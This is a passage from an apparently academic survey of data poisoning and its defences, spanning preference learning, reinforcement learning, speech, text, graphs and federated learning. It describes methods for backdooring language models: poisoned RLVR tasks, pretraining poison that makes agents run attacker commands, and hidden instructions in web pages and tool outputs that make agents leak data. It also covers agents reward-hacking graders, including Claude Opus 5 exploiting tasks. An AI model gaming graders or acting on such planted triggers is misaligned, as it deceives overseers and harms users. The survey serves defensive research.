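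Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that the attack doesn't hurt safety, but the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. Random flipping raised it to 13.7%, so careful selection limited the increase but didn't prevent it. They also tried flipping only pairs whose prompts contained the word "How". The model then gave longer answers to 70% of questions beginning with "How" and to 54% of other prompts, so this ordinary word was a weak trigger.

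A model can also learn to prefer the attacker's answers without reliably producing them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs used for DPO to plant a backdoor. After training, two models preferred the attacker's answer on about 99% of the poisoned training pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%. But the attack succeeded on only 30% of new cases for one model and 7% for the other. The paper tentatively attributes this to DPO training on the relative probabilities of two answers. An answer whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand may overtake the rejected answer and still almost never appear.

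### Correct preferences with altered pictures

The norm bound for images applies again when the preference data include pictures. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images. One of their poisoned pairs might show a green traffic light, with "green" as the chosen answer and "red" as the rejected one. Both labels are correct, but the attacker has changed each pixel value by up to 8/255. Training on many such pairs teaches the model to call red traffic lights green.

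The attack is gradient matching with the DPO loss in place of a classifier's loss. The victim starts from published model weights, so the attacker can compute gradients at the exact parameters where the victim's training begins. This gives the attacker a considerable advantage over one whose victim starts from unknown random parameters.

The table shows the percentage of new, unaltered pictures for which Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, gave the attacker's answer. In the identity task, the attacker wanted the model to mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. The last row shows an attack that swaps the chosen and rejected answers without altering the pictures.

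| Change to the preference data | Identity (2% poisoned) | Car colour (5% poisoned) | Traffic light (2% poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Random noise | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature collision | 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Gradient matching | 79.8 | 66.5 | 98 |
| Flipped preferences | 83.8 | 64 | 98.5 |

Faint noise on correctly labelled pairs worked about as well as false labels. The model still answered correctly about the other class, such as green traffic lights, in 86% to 98% of cases. Feature collision worked poorly, as it had against image classifiers trained from scratch. Preference learning is therefore vulnerable to the same attacks as image classification, at least when the attacker knows the starting weights and the answers are short. Short answers may matter a lot, because when a model is choosing between "red" and "green", the attack only has to change their relative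 probability.

### Changing how the environment responds

The boxes in the corridor are an instance of a problem that Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, set out in general form. The attacker knows the task and wants the agent to learn a target policy π†. Write P for the true transition probabilities, P̂ for the altered ones, and ρ for the average reward per step that a policy earns. The attacker solves

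$$\begin{aligned} \min_{\hat P}\;& \Bigg(\sum_{s,a}\Big(\sum_{s'}\big|\hat P(s,a,s') - P(s,a,s')\big|\Big)^p\Bigg)^{1/p} \\ \text{subject to}\;& \rho(\pi^\dagger,\hat P) \ge \rho(\pi,\hat P) + m \;\text{ for every other policy } \pi \\ & \hat P(s,a,s') \ge \delta\,P(s,a,s') \end{aligned}$$

The inner sum is the size of the change to one action in one state. With p = 1 the attacker minimises the total of these changes, and as p approaches infinity only the largest change counts. Blocking the robot's corridor half the time has a size of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in either case, because only one action changes. The target policy must outperform the alternatives by a margin m. The last line, with a small positive δ, keeps every possible transition possible, so the agent can still reach every state.

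With 100 states and two actions, the target policy must outperform about 10³⁰ others. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker needs to check only the 100 that differ from the target in a single state.

When the attacker changes rewards instead, this problem is convex and always has a solution. Changing transitions is harder because the attacker can only steer the agent toward rewards that already exist. For example, if every action in every state earned the same reward, no change to the transitions could make one policy better than another.

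In the row of five squares, an agent that bumps into the wall forever loses 0.1 at every step, which is worth −1 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. No step earns less than −0.1, so no behaviour can be worth less than −1. An attacker who alters only the other transitions can therefore, at best, make endless bumping tie with the alternatives. An attacker who can alter the rewards needs to add a bonus of only 0.15 to make bumping the best choice.

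Rakhsha and colleagues give a sufficient condition for success. Let V be the value of each state under the target policy, V_min the lowest of these values, and B(s) the expected value of the next state after taking the target action in s. Let D be the longest expected travel time between any two states. Leaving out a small term that depends on δ, the attack is possible if

$$R(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) + B(s) \;\ge\; R(s,a) + V_{\min} + m(1+D)$$

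for every action a that the attacker has to make less attractive. The left side is what the target action offers. The right side is what the other action would offer if it led straight to the worst state, plus an allowance for the margin. An attacker therefore needs somewhere bad enough to send the agent.

In a simulation with four states, reward attacks worked at every margin tested, up to 1, but transition attacks became impossible above 0.85. In the extended version of the paper, Rakhsha and colleagues let the attacker change rewards and transitions together, with a separate penalty for each, and found that this led to a lower total penalty than changing only one.

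An attacker may also have to keep making changes while the agent learns. In that case, Rakhsha and colleagues leave the outcomes of the target actions unaltered, as Rangi and colleagues did with rewards, so the average change per step falls towards zero as the agent learns to choose those actions. The solution with the smallest one-off change often alters the outcomes of the target actions too, so the attacker would have to keep making changes at every step indefinitely.

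### The same environment misleads different learners

Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker must know the task. In *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (2021), Xu, Wang and colleagues look for attacks that need less knowledge of the victim. The victim crosses a grid of squares at different heights, and its chance of moving to a neighbouring square depends on the difference in height. The attacker is also a reinforcement learner, and it adjusts the heights at intervals while the victim trains.

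The attacker tries to minimise the difference between the victim's behaviour in the altered grid and the ideal, in which the victim follows the target policy in the original grid. The attacker measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. This single number therefore reflects both the failure to control the victim and the changes to the environment.

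By the end of training, the victim took the target action in 95% of the chosen states. Under two versions of the adaptive reward attack by Zhang and colleagues, it did so in 85% and 40%. Xu and colleagues then trained the attacker against one learning algorithm and used it on victims with another. The success rate was above 80% for every combination of three algorithms.

By contrast, Foley and colleagues' perturbed Atari frames failed on a separately trained agent, even though both agents used the same algorithm. Xu and colleagues explain that the environment determines which policy is best, while the learning algorithm affects only how quickly an agent finds it. Blocking a corridor therefore makes it a bad route for any robot, whereas a perturbed frame has to push a particular network's parameters in a particular direction.

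Transfer involved large changes. In one grid, the attacker raised the probability that a move would fail by 0.793, a change of 1.586 on Rakhsha and colleagues' measure, which has a maximum of 2. The attack penalises large changes but sets no limit on them. The grids were also very simple.

In a follow-up under the same title, Xu (2022) assumes an attacker who knows neither the learner nor the environment's transition probabilities, and who infers the information needed from the agent's recorded behaviour. The attacker can change only settings such as gravity or friction. Part of the penalty on the attack is the straight-line distance between the altered and normal settings, divided by the largest distance allowed. This is close to an ℓ2 bound on an image, but it applies to physical properties of the training environment instead of pixels.

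### Why reward hacking needs no perturbation

A norm bound limits how far altered data can differ from the original. Reward hacking requires no alteration, because the original reward function already favours the wrong behaviour. The agent can therefore misbehave under any norm bound, including ε = 0.

Large action gaps don't help against a flawed reward function either. They protect a Q-learner from altered rewards because an attacker has to overcome the best action's lead, but here the unwanted action has the lead. The robot earns 8 points for taking parcels to the shop and 7 for delivering them properly, so an attacker who wanted proper delivery would have to overcome that gap.

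Much of the recent evidence concerns language models that carry out tasks on a computer. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) points out that public training environments calculate the reward from the end of an episode, for example by running tests on the finished code or comparing a database with its intended final state. This reward is reliable only if the agent has to do the task to get it, but an agent that can run commands can often get it in other ways. Agents take these shortcuts when they can, and training on the resulting rewards teaches them to do so.

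*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) audited five benchmarks for command-line agents and found exploitable graders on many tasks. Some tasks had several exploits, and finding them did not require access to the grader's code. The paper also cites earlier evidence that environments open to reward hacking contribute disproportionately to misalignment (goals or behaviour that developers did not intend) in language models.

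### When an attacker supplies the tasks

An attacker can exploit a reward function without changing it when a developer trains a model on tasks from outside sources. Guo, Shi and colleagues did this in *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) with models trained on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Their attacker contributes 200 tasks, about 2% of the training set, and does not change the checking program. Each task combines an ordinary problem with a harmful request, so that a model that refuses the request also misses the reward for the problem.

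After training, five models complied with 60% to 76% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. Models trained without the poisoned tasks complied with 11% to 26%. Performance on ordinary problems hardly changed. The checker had awarded every point correctly, since the model had solved the problem each time it earned one. In the office robot example, the shop owner has supplied delivery jobs whose only open route leads through the lobby.

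According to the paper, 200 tasks are enough regardless of dataset size, so the poisoning rate is again a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

Attackers can also corrupt the places where agents gather their training data. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studies a setup in which a capable model browses websites and uses software tools, and the developer trains a smaller model to imitate its recorded actions. In some of the pages or tool outputs, the attacker hides instructions that lead the capable model to take a harmful action next to a trigger. The attacker poisons 2.3% to 5% of the recordings this way, without needing access to the dataset.

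Boisvert and colleagues report that a small number of poisoned demonstrations made agents leak confidential information with over 80% success. Later reinforcement learning based on task outcomes improved the agents' normal performance but did not remove the backdoor. That makes sense if the reward depends only on completing the task, because leaking information along the way then doesn't lower the reward. Although they call their method "environment poisoning", the smaller model learns by imitation, so the attack corrupts demonstrations rather than changing which policy earns the most reward.

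Ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen an earlier attack, as the title of *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) indicates. The attacker poisons an earlier stage of training and has no access to the later rewards, tasks or training program. The attack works through the model's use of outside tools, which developers seldom monitor during training. The paper compares this with OpenAI's accidental "goblin" episode, in which a reward signal caused unwanted behaviour in a released model. Nobody noticed the signal until a leaked system prompt drew public attention to the behaviour.

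### A different class of attack, or poisoning with another budget?

Standard classifications of attacks have little room for reward hacking. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. The attacker alters something in each case. A shop owner who knows that the robot's program accepts any scanner has altered nothing, and may gain from the flaw without doing anything.

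The remedy also differs. Removing suspicious records can't help when every record is accurate, so the developer has to repair the reward function. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* did this automatically for 295 tasks that Claude Opus 5 had exploited. For 201 of them, a model then failed in all three new attempts to exploit the repaired version. A better grader would not have stopped Jian and Yang's attack, because the preferences were correct and the problem was in the pictures.

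The argument for treating these attacks as poisoning is that the attacker solves the same two-level problem, and only the budget differs. The budget is a number of flips for preference labels, a change in probabilities for environments, and a number of tasks for Guo and colleagues' attack. The malicious simulator that plants backdoors while every reward stays genuine also fits this description.

That argument is convincing when someone deliberately supplies corrupted material. It doesn't extend to accidental reward hacking, which has no attacker and no attack budget. The same flawed grader can therefore count as poisoning if an attacker wrote it and as an ordinary bug if the developer did, even though the model learns the same behaviour either way.

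A norm bound of 8/255 per pixel is meant to keep each altered picture inconspicuous, whereas a limit of 200 corrupted tasks doesn't restrict how strange each task looks. Guo and colleagues' tasks contain harmful requests and explicit instructions about when to refuse, so a person who read one would probably notice. Their attack therefore depends on nobody reading the training tasks, while an attack on images can go unnoticed even if a person looks at every picture.

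## Do norm bounds fit text, speech, graphs and shared model updates?

Pixel values can change by tiny amounts that people overlook. Sound also varies continuously, but people easily hear some small changes. Words and the links in a graph can't change by tiny amounts, so attacks on them have to be limited in some other way. When many participants train a shared model, the defender sets the norm bound on their updates.

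### Art and image generators

Anyone can fine-tune an image generator on an artist's pictures to imitate the artist's style. The tool described in *Glaze* (2023) slightly perturbs pictures before the artist posts them, so that a generator trained on them learns the wrong style. Artists had downloaded it more than 740,000 times by June 2023. Its developers warned that it was "not a permanent solution" and could not protect a style that people could copy from older, unprotected work.

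Later tests supported the warning. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found that imitators could get around Glaze with "noisy upscaling", which adds random noise to a picture and then uses another image model to restore it. When Glaze 2.0 came out, the researchers repeated some of their experiments at its highest setting. The perturbations were more visible but protected the pictures no better. They did not repeat their full user study, so the evidence on version 2.0 is weaker.

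Nightshade, a related tool, is meant to make a generator draw the wrong thing for a chosen word, such as a cat when the user asks for a dog. The tests of Glaze are weak evidence about Nightshade because the two tools have different goals.

### Speech

A digital recording is a list of numbers, so an attacker can limit how much each one changes. But a change of the same size ε can be obvious in a pause and inaudible under a loud vowel. *HiddenSpeaker* (Zhang and Huang, 2024) also argues that hearing is more sensitive than sight to subtle changes. Researchers therefore supplement or replace the norm with other measures, such as loudness in decibels, hearing thresholds at different frequencies, or a speech intelligibility score.

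Zhang and Huang adapted error-minimising noise, which is used to make images unlearnable, to software that checks whether two recordings come from the same speaker. They set ε to 0.005 and penalised changes in the frequency content and intelligibility of the speech. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the software is set to wrongly accept and wrongly reject speakers equally often. Training on the perturbed recordings raised it from 4.8% to 24.9%, while random noise raised it only to 5.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so the software still learned to tell speakers apart to some extent.

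Targeted attacks needed more redesign. A typical speech recogniser cuts a recording into short frames and classifies each one, so making it output "nine" instead of "eight" takes a series of errors. *VenoMave* (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) poisons the data for each of these errors separately. It pulls the average features of several poisoned frames towards those of the target frame, as bullseye polytope does with images. The attack succeeded 86.7% of the time when it poisoned 0.17% of a spoken-digit dataset, or about 25 seconds of audio. With a larger vocabulary, it succeeded 80% of the time.

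Bullseye polytope had rarely worked against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch. Aghakhani and colleagues retrained their surrogate networks from scratch at every step of the optimisation, which probably helped, and recognising digits is a small task. Listeners transcribed more than 85% of the poisoned recordings correctly, so the labels still fitted, but the noise may have been audible.

*Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) adapts a clean-label backdoor from image classification to a model that turns spoken commands into instructions. The trigger is a short car horn that makes the model interpret "activate" as "deactivate". The attack perturbs recordings of "deactivate" within an ℓ2 bound so that another model misclassifies them as "activate", then adds the horn. The table shows success rates in percent. The poisoning rates are shares of the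 eligible recordings, not of the whole dataset.

| Recordings poisoned | Labels changed | Clean-label, random recordings | Clean-label, hardest recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.7 | 21.0 | 79.5 |
| 10% | 99.7 | 97.0 | 99.8 |
| 20% | 97.6 | 94.3 | 99.7 |

The "hardest" recordings are those that a clean model is most likely to get wrong. Poisoning them gave 99.3% success at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, but that figure is unreliable because success at rates below about 2.5% jumped between less than 25% and nearly 100%. The horn also had to be fairly loud. When it was 40 decibels quieter than the speech during training, the attack succeeded less than 6% of the time.

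Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSpeech*, use noise to stop people from cloning a voice. They found that they couldn't simply minimise a speech generator's whole training loss, as they could with an image classifier. One generator has eight losses, including one that depends only on the text, and other generators have different ones. They chose a narrower objective that different generators share, and added a penalty for audible noise because a norm may not match human hearing.

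Such protection may not last. *De-AntiFake* (2025) tested three protection techniques against six cloning methods and found that cleaning the recordings before cloning could undermine the protection. *SceneGuard* (2025) replaces imperceptible noise with audible background sounds that suit the recording. This reduced the similarity between the cloned and real voices by 5.5%. The paper calls the protection strong and reports very high statistical significance, which shows that the reduction is real but not that it is large enough to spoil a clone.

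### Text

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Moving the embedding of "good" by a small ε produces numbers that belong to no word, so an attacker can't write the result into a document. Attackers can still use gradients to choose which word to substitute. If e(w) is the embedding of the current word and g is the gradient of the attacker's loss at that point, replacing w with s changes the loss by approximately

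$$\big(e(s)-e(w)\big)^\top g$$

The attacker estimates how much each word in the vocabulary would lower the loss and picks the one with the largest estimated drop. The estimate is less reliable for a word than for a pixel because the new word may be far from the old one.

*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) combined this search with the look-ahead method of *MetaPoison*. The attack caused a film-review classifier to label negative sentences as positive when they mentioned a James Bond film. Fifty poisoned examples among about 67,000 achieved this 49% of the time without mentioning the film. Poisoned examples that did mention it succeeded every time. Accuracy on other reviews fell by at most 0.1 points. Searching for the film's name was unlikely to reveal the concealed examples, but they were not hard to find by reading because they contained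 garbled sentences with false labels.

Counting edits is another possible budget, but a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TextCloak*, instead train a language model to rewrite text so that other models learn little from it. For b texts, with uᵢ the original and ũᵢ the rewritten version, they require

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\cos\big(E(u_i),E(\tilde u_i)\big)\ge\tau_{\text{sem}}, \qquad \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\min\left\{1,\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(u_i)}{\mathrm{PPL}(\tilde u_i)}\right\}\ge\tau_{\text{nat}}$$

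E turns a text into numbers that represent its meaning, and PPL is perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model. The thresholds τ are the closest equivalent to ε, but they apply to averages across texts. If nine texts stay the same and the tenth has a similarity of 0.5, the average is still 0.95. The training method penalises violations but doesn't guarantee that either limit is met.

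*Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) had already adapted error-minimising noise to text classification and question answering by changing words. Zhao and colleagues argue that low training loss is a poor guide for large language models because these models already contain so much knowledge. They therefore fine-tune a surrogate on the rewritten text and measure its errors on clean text. They report that the method consistently impaired fine-tuning across six datasets and nine models.

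### Counting documents

Developers of language models collect training text from across the web, so an attacker's main limit is how much text they can get included. Earlier researchers assumed that attackers needed a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

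They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest got more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

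The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

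Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The study also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a separate backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour: an agent running an attacker's command on the user's computer. The backdoor survived clean post-training and was stronger in larger models. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned and an ordinary file path as the trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 93% for one with 4 billion. With a rare string as the trigger, the larger model's rate was only 10.5%.

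When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string triggered the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced it. This result comes from a single training run. The attack used ten times as many documents as the gibberish experiment but had only a slight effect on this harder task.

Model size had the opposite effect in Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, where the poison made models favour one company over another. After fine-tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the poison's effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Graf and colleagues also estimated that text posted in public comments would reach the training data from about 0.13% of web pages. At that rate, an attacker would have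 to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data.

Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained on these lists never answered in German. With 100,000 ordinary lists for other users added to the training data, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, though no training example contained a German word.

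Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned lists alone don't show the model whether the name or the task matters, and that the clean lists provide the contrast. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, but its effect also depends on the content of the clean data, so neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the data fully describes an attacker's budget.

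The poisoning rate does matter for general damage to a language model. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ρ of the training tokens and found that perplexity on clean text rose by approximately Cρᵃ, where C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. Availability attacks on image classifiers likewise depend on how much clean data remains.

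### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as the users of a social network and their friendships. A graph neural network can use the edges to classify the nodes, for example to identify fake accounts. As with preference labels, an edge either exists (1) or doesn't (0), so the ℓ∞ size of an attack is the same however many edges it changes. *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (2023) instead limits the number of changed edges, which is an ℓ0 budget. According to *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022), this budget is usually at most 5% of the original graph's edges.

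In a network with 1,000 users and 5,000 friendships, a budget of 5% of the friendships allows 250 changes. These may be hard to notice if they are spread across the network, but 250 new friends for someone who had three would look strange. Both cases use the same amount of the total budget.

The optimisation methods used on images work on graphs after some adaptation. *FocusedCleaner* (2022) describes two attacks that treat graph poisoning as a two-level problem. Metattack computes a gradient for every pair of nodes, changes the edge with the largest useful gradient, and repeats this until the budget runs out. MinMax temporarily allows edges to have values between 0 and 1, optimises them with projected gradient descent, and then uses the result to randomly sample a graph in which each edge is either present or absent.

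Attackers can also alter the nodes' features, such as the details in a user's profile. A pixel-style bound would fit features that are continuous numbers. However, *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) reports that changing edges is more effective than changing features.

### Shared model updates

In federated learning, participants such as phones or hospitals keep their data local and train copies of a shared model. Each sends its update, the change in the model's parameters, to a server that combines all the updates. An attacker can poison a participant's data or send a false update directly.

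The server can limit the length of every update. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), it replaces participant k's update Δwₖ with

$$\frac{\Delta w_k}{\max\big(1,\; \|\Delta w_k\|_2 / M\big)}$$

The server shrinks any update longer than M to length M and leaves the rest unchanged. This clipping mainly stops attackers from exaggerating their updates. Suppose the server averages 100 updates and honest ones have a length of about 1. An attacker can send an update of length 100, which contributes a length of 1 to the average. With M = 1, clipping reduces that contribution to 0.01. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* cites an experiment on handwritten characters in which clipping and a little random noise weakened such backdoors.

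Clipping does not change an update's direction, so if 20 of the 100 participants are fake and send the same update of length 1, together they can still move the model by 0.2 in every round. *MPAF* (2022) found that fake participants could lower the model's accuracy substantially despite clipping.

Clipping is also less effective against backdoors with triggers. *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (2023) explains that adding a trigger to the training data barely changes the length of the update. Gradient matching would probably get past the limit too, because it matches only the gradient's direction. A very low M would restrict these attacks more, but *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) points out that it also reduces what the model learns from honest participants.

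Researchers disagree about how serious the threat is. *Neurotoxin* (2022) cites work that found poisoning ineffective in federated learning, but notes that this work mainly studied attacks on overall performance rather than backdoors.

| Data | Usual budget | Did image methods carry over? | Where evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures for image generators | Small changes to pixels | Yes, but imitators could get around Glaze | Nightshade |
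| Speech | A norm bound, often with limits on loudness or audibility | Yes, for targeted, backdoor and availability attacks | Large vocabularies and lasting protection against cloning |
| Text | Number of poisoned documents or edits, or similarity thresholds | Partly, with gradients used to choose words | Complex behaviours, models above 13 billion parameters, and unlearnable text |
| Graphs | Number of changed edges, usually at most 5% | Yes, after adaptation to edges that either exist or don't | How success rates compare with those on images |
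| Federated updates | Length of each update, set by the server | Partly, since triggers in local data can get past the limit | Gradient matching under clipping |

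## Do the defences carry over?

Many defences against poisoning fail once an attacker adapts to them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. Researchers first developed such proofs for image classifiers, and one approach, based on voting, carries over to agents that learn from a fixed dataset.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into parts and trains a separate classifier on each. A fixed formula, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, determines which part the image goes to, so poisoning one image can't move any other image to a different part. The classifiers then vote on the label of each new image.

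Suppose there are five parts. Adding or removing one training image changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. If all five classifiers vote "dog", the attacker has to change three votes to change the result, so the result is safe against two added or removed images. A 4–1 vote is safe against one, and a 3–2 vote against none. In general, the number of added or removed images a result can withstand is half the winner's lead, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Altering an image counts as two changes, because the original is removed from one part and the altered version may be added to another. Even a unanimous vote is therefore only certain to withstand one altered image.

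The proof assumes that a single poisoned image gives the attacker full control over a classifier, so it holds for changes of any size and for false labels. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't work on a model trained on clean data.

On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions. That takes at least 1,000 classifiers, each trained on about 60 digits or fewer. On CIFAR-10, they certified half of the images against only nine insertions or deletions. Gradient matching usually alters 500 CIFAR-10 images, which counts as 1,000 insertions and deletions, far more than this guarantee covers. Voting might still stop such an attack, but the proof doesn't show that it would. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) refined the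 method in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, raising the share of certified CIFAR-10 images by at most 3.87 percentage points.

### Guarantees for small changes to many images

A guarantee that assumes a limit on the number of poisoned images doesn't cover an attack that adds faint noise to all of them. To cover that attack, the guarantee has to depend on the size of the changes. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) presents a method that bounds the parameters a model could end up with under any attack within a given budget.

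Suppose a parameter starts at 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the attacker can push the gradient anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2. After one step, the parameter lies between 0.88 and 0.92. The next gradient depends on both the poisoned data and this range, so the range tends to widen as training continues. If every parameter value in the final range gives a picture the same label, no attack within the budget can change that label. The method works with ordinary gradient-based training.

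Levine and Feizi describe another guarantee of this type, which holds as long as the ℓ2 norm of the changes to the whole training set stays within a limit. The largest limit reported for a set of 13,007 handwritten digits was 2. Noise of 8/255 on every pixel of one digit has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.88, so this limit covers such noise on only five images.

### From one label to a whole episode

A certificate for a classifier covers one label, and a certificate for an agent can cover its action in one state, such as braking for a pedestrian. The agent's owner may also want a guarantee about the return over an episode. This is harder to provide because one changed action leads to new states, where the poison may change further actions.

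*COPA* adapts voting to offline reinforcement learning and provides both kinds of certificate. It divides the dataset by trajectory (one recorded episode), trains a policy on each part, and chooses each action by a vote among the policies. The attacker may add, remove or replace a limited number of trajectories and change anything in them, including observations, actions and rewards.

The certificate for a single action works as it does for a label. To bound the return, *COPA* works out which actions could win the vote after a given amount of poisoning, simulates each one, and repeats this in every state that follows. This produces a tree of possible episodes, and the lowest return in the tree is the guarantee. The environment must be deterministic, and the tree grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The experiments therefore covered only the first 400 steps of Freeway and the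 first 75 steps of Breakout.

Unlike a classifier of separate pictures, an agent can also count votes from recent states, because the right action often stays the same for several steps. In an example from the paper, six policies split 3–3 on the current state, so poisoning one of them could change the action. Over the last seven states, the vote is 36 to 6. Even if an attacker controls two policies and turns all 14 of their votes, the original action still wins 22 to 20.

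Counting votes over several states helps only if the right action changes slowly. In *COPA*'s tests with DQN policies, using four states instead of one raised the average score slightly in Freeway, from about 11 to 12, but lowered it in Breakout, from about 60 to 15.

### Certificates from differential privacy

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data. Training is differentially private if changing a few records barely affects the probability of any outcome. The method achieves this by adding random noise to the parameter updates. It uses a training algorithm from federated learning to cover changes to whole trajectories.

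Let D be the clean dataset and D̃ any version of it with up to r changes. Write M for the randomised training procedure and S for any set of policies. Training must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\kappa}\,\Pr[M(\tilde D)\in S] + \delta$$

where κ and δ are small if r is small or the noise is large. If returns lie between 0 and b, and J is the expected return after clean training, then the expected return after poisoning is at least

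$$e^{-\kappa}\,(J - b\delta)$$

With κ = 0.69 and a negligible δ, an attacker can at most halve the expected return. Unlike *COPA*'s, this guarantee holds for random environments, continuous actions and episodes of any length. But the expected return is an average over the randomness of both training and the game, so an individual policy could do worse.

Liu and colleagues also certify single actions by taking a vote among 50 policies trained with different noise. The table shows results for DQN. "Tolerated" means the number of changes guaranteed not to alter the action, averaged over the steps of an episode.

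| Game | Training | Score without poisoning | Trajectories tolerated | Transitions tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Ordinary | 20.1 | – | – |
| Freeway | *COPA* | 16.4 | 10.1 | – |
| Freeway | Private, low noise | 16.9 | 32.6 | 128.1 |
| Freeway | Private, high noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 160.0 |
| Breakout | Ordinary | 385.4 | – | – |
| Breakout | *COPA* | 325.7 | 6.6 | – |
| Breakout | Private, medium noise | 320.8 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
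| Breakout | Private, high noise | 268.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |

The improvement over *COPA* is large in Freeway but small in Breakout if the two methods have similar scores without poisoning. The true difference may be larger, because *COPA* counts a replaced trajectory as two changes and Liu and colleagues count it as one. Protection lowers the score substantially in both games. With another learning algorithm, C51, the highest noise level reduced the Breakout score from 389 to 103.

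Liu and colleagues guarantee an episode return of at least half the clean performance with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned in Freeway (about 70 of 976) and 2.05% in Breakout (about 75 of 3,648). They compare the Freeway result with 0.008% for *COPA*, but 0.008% of 976 is less than one trajectory, so the two percentages probably refer to datasets of different sizes.

If an attacker can pick individual transitions, the guarantee covers roughly ten times as many changes. That would be about 700 of the two million transitions, or 0.035%, so the 7% figure doesn't apply to freely chosen transitions.

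Both methods count altered records and ignore how much each one changes. They therefore offer no guarantee against the MUTE noise from *Benchmarking Without Teaching*, which slightly alters every frame. Both also need a fixed dataset, so they don't cover agents that gather their own data, such as the Atari agents that Foley and colleagues poisoned.

Bounding the parameters that training on poisoned data can reach could in principle cover small perturbations to the data in behaviour cloning, but someone would still have to derive a bound on the return from the bound on the parameters.

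### Working back to the true rewards

Large action gaps and range checks on rewards can prevent some reward attacks. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) instead assume the attacker has already changed the rewards, and try to limit the damage. Their attacker, like Ma and colleagues', makes the smallest change to the rewards (here in the ℓ2 norm) that puts a target policy ahead by a chosen margin, with no limit on the size of that change.

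An attacker who changes the data as little as possible makes alternatives to the target policy look only as bad as necessary. The alternatives the attacker has suppressed therefore end up behind the target policy by exactly the chosen margin, which is a clue that the data has been poisoned.

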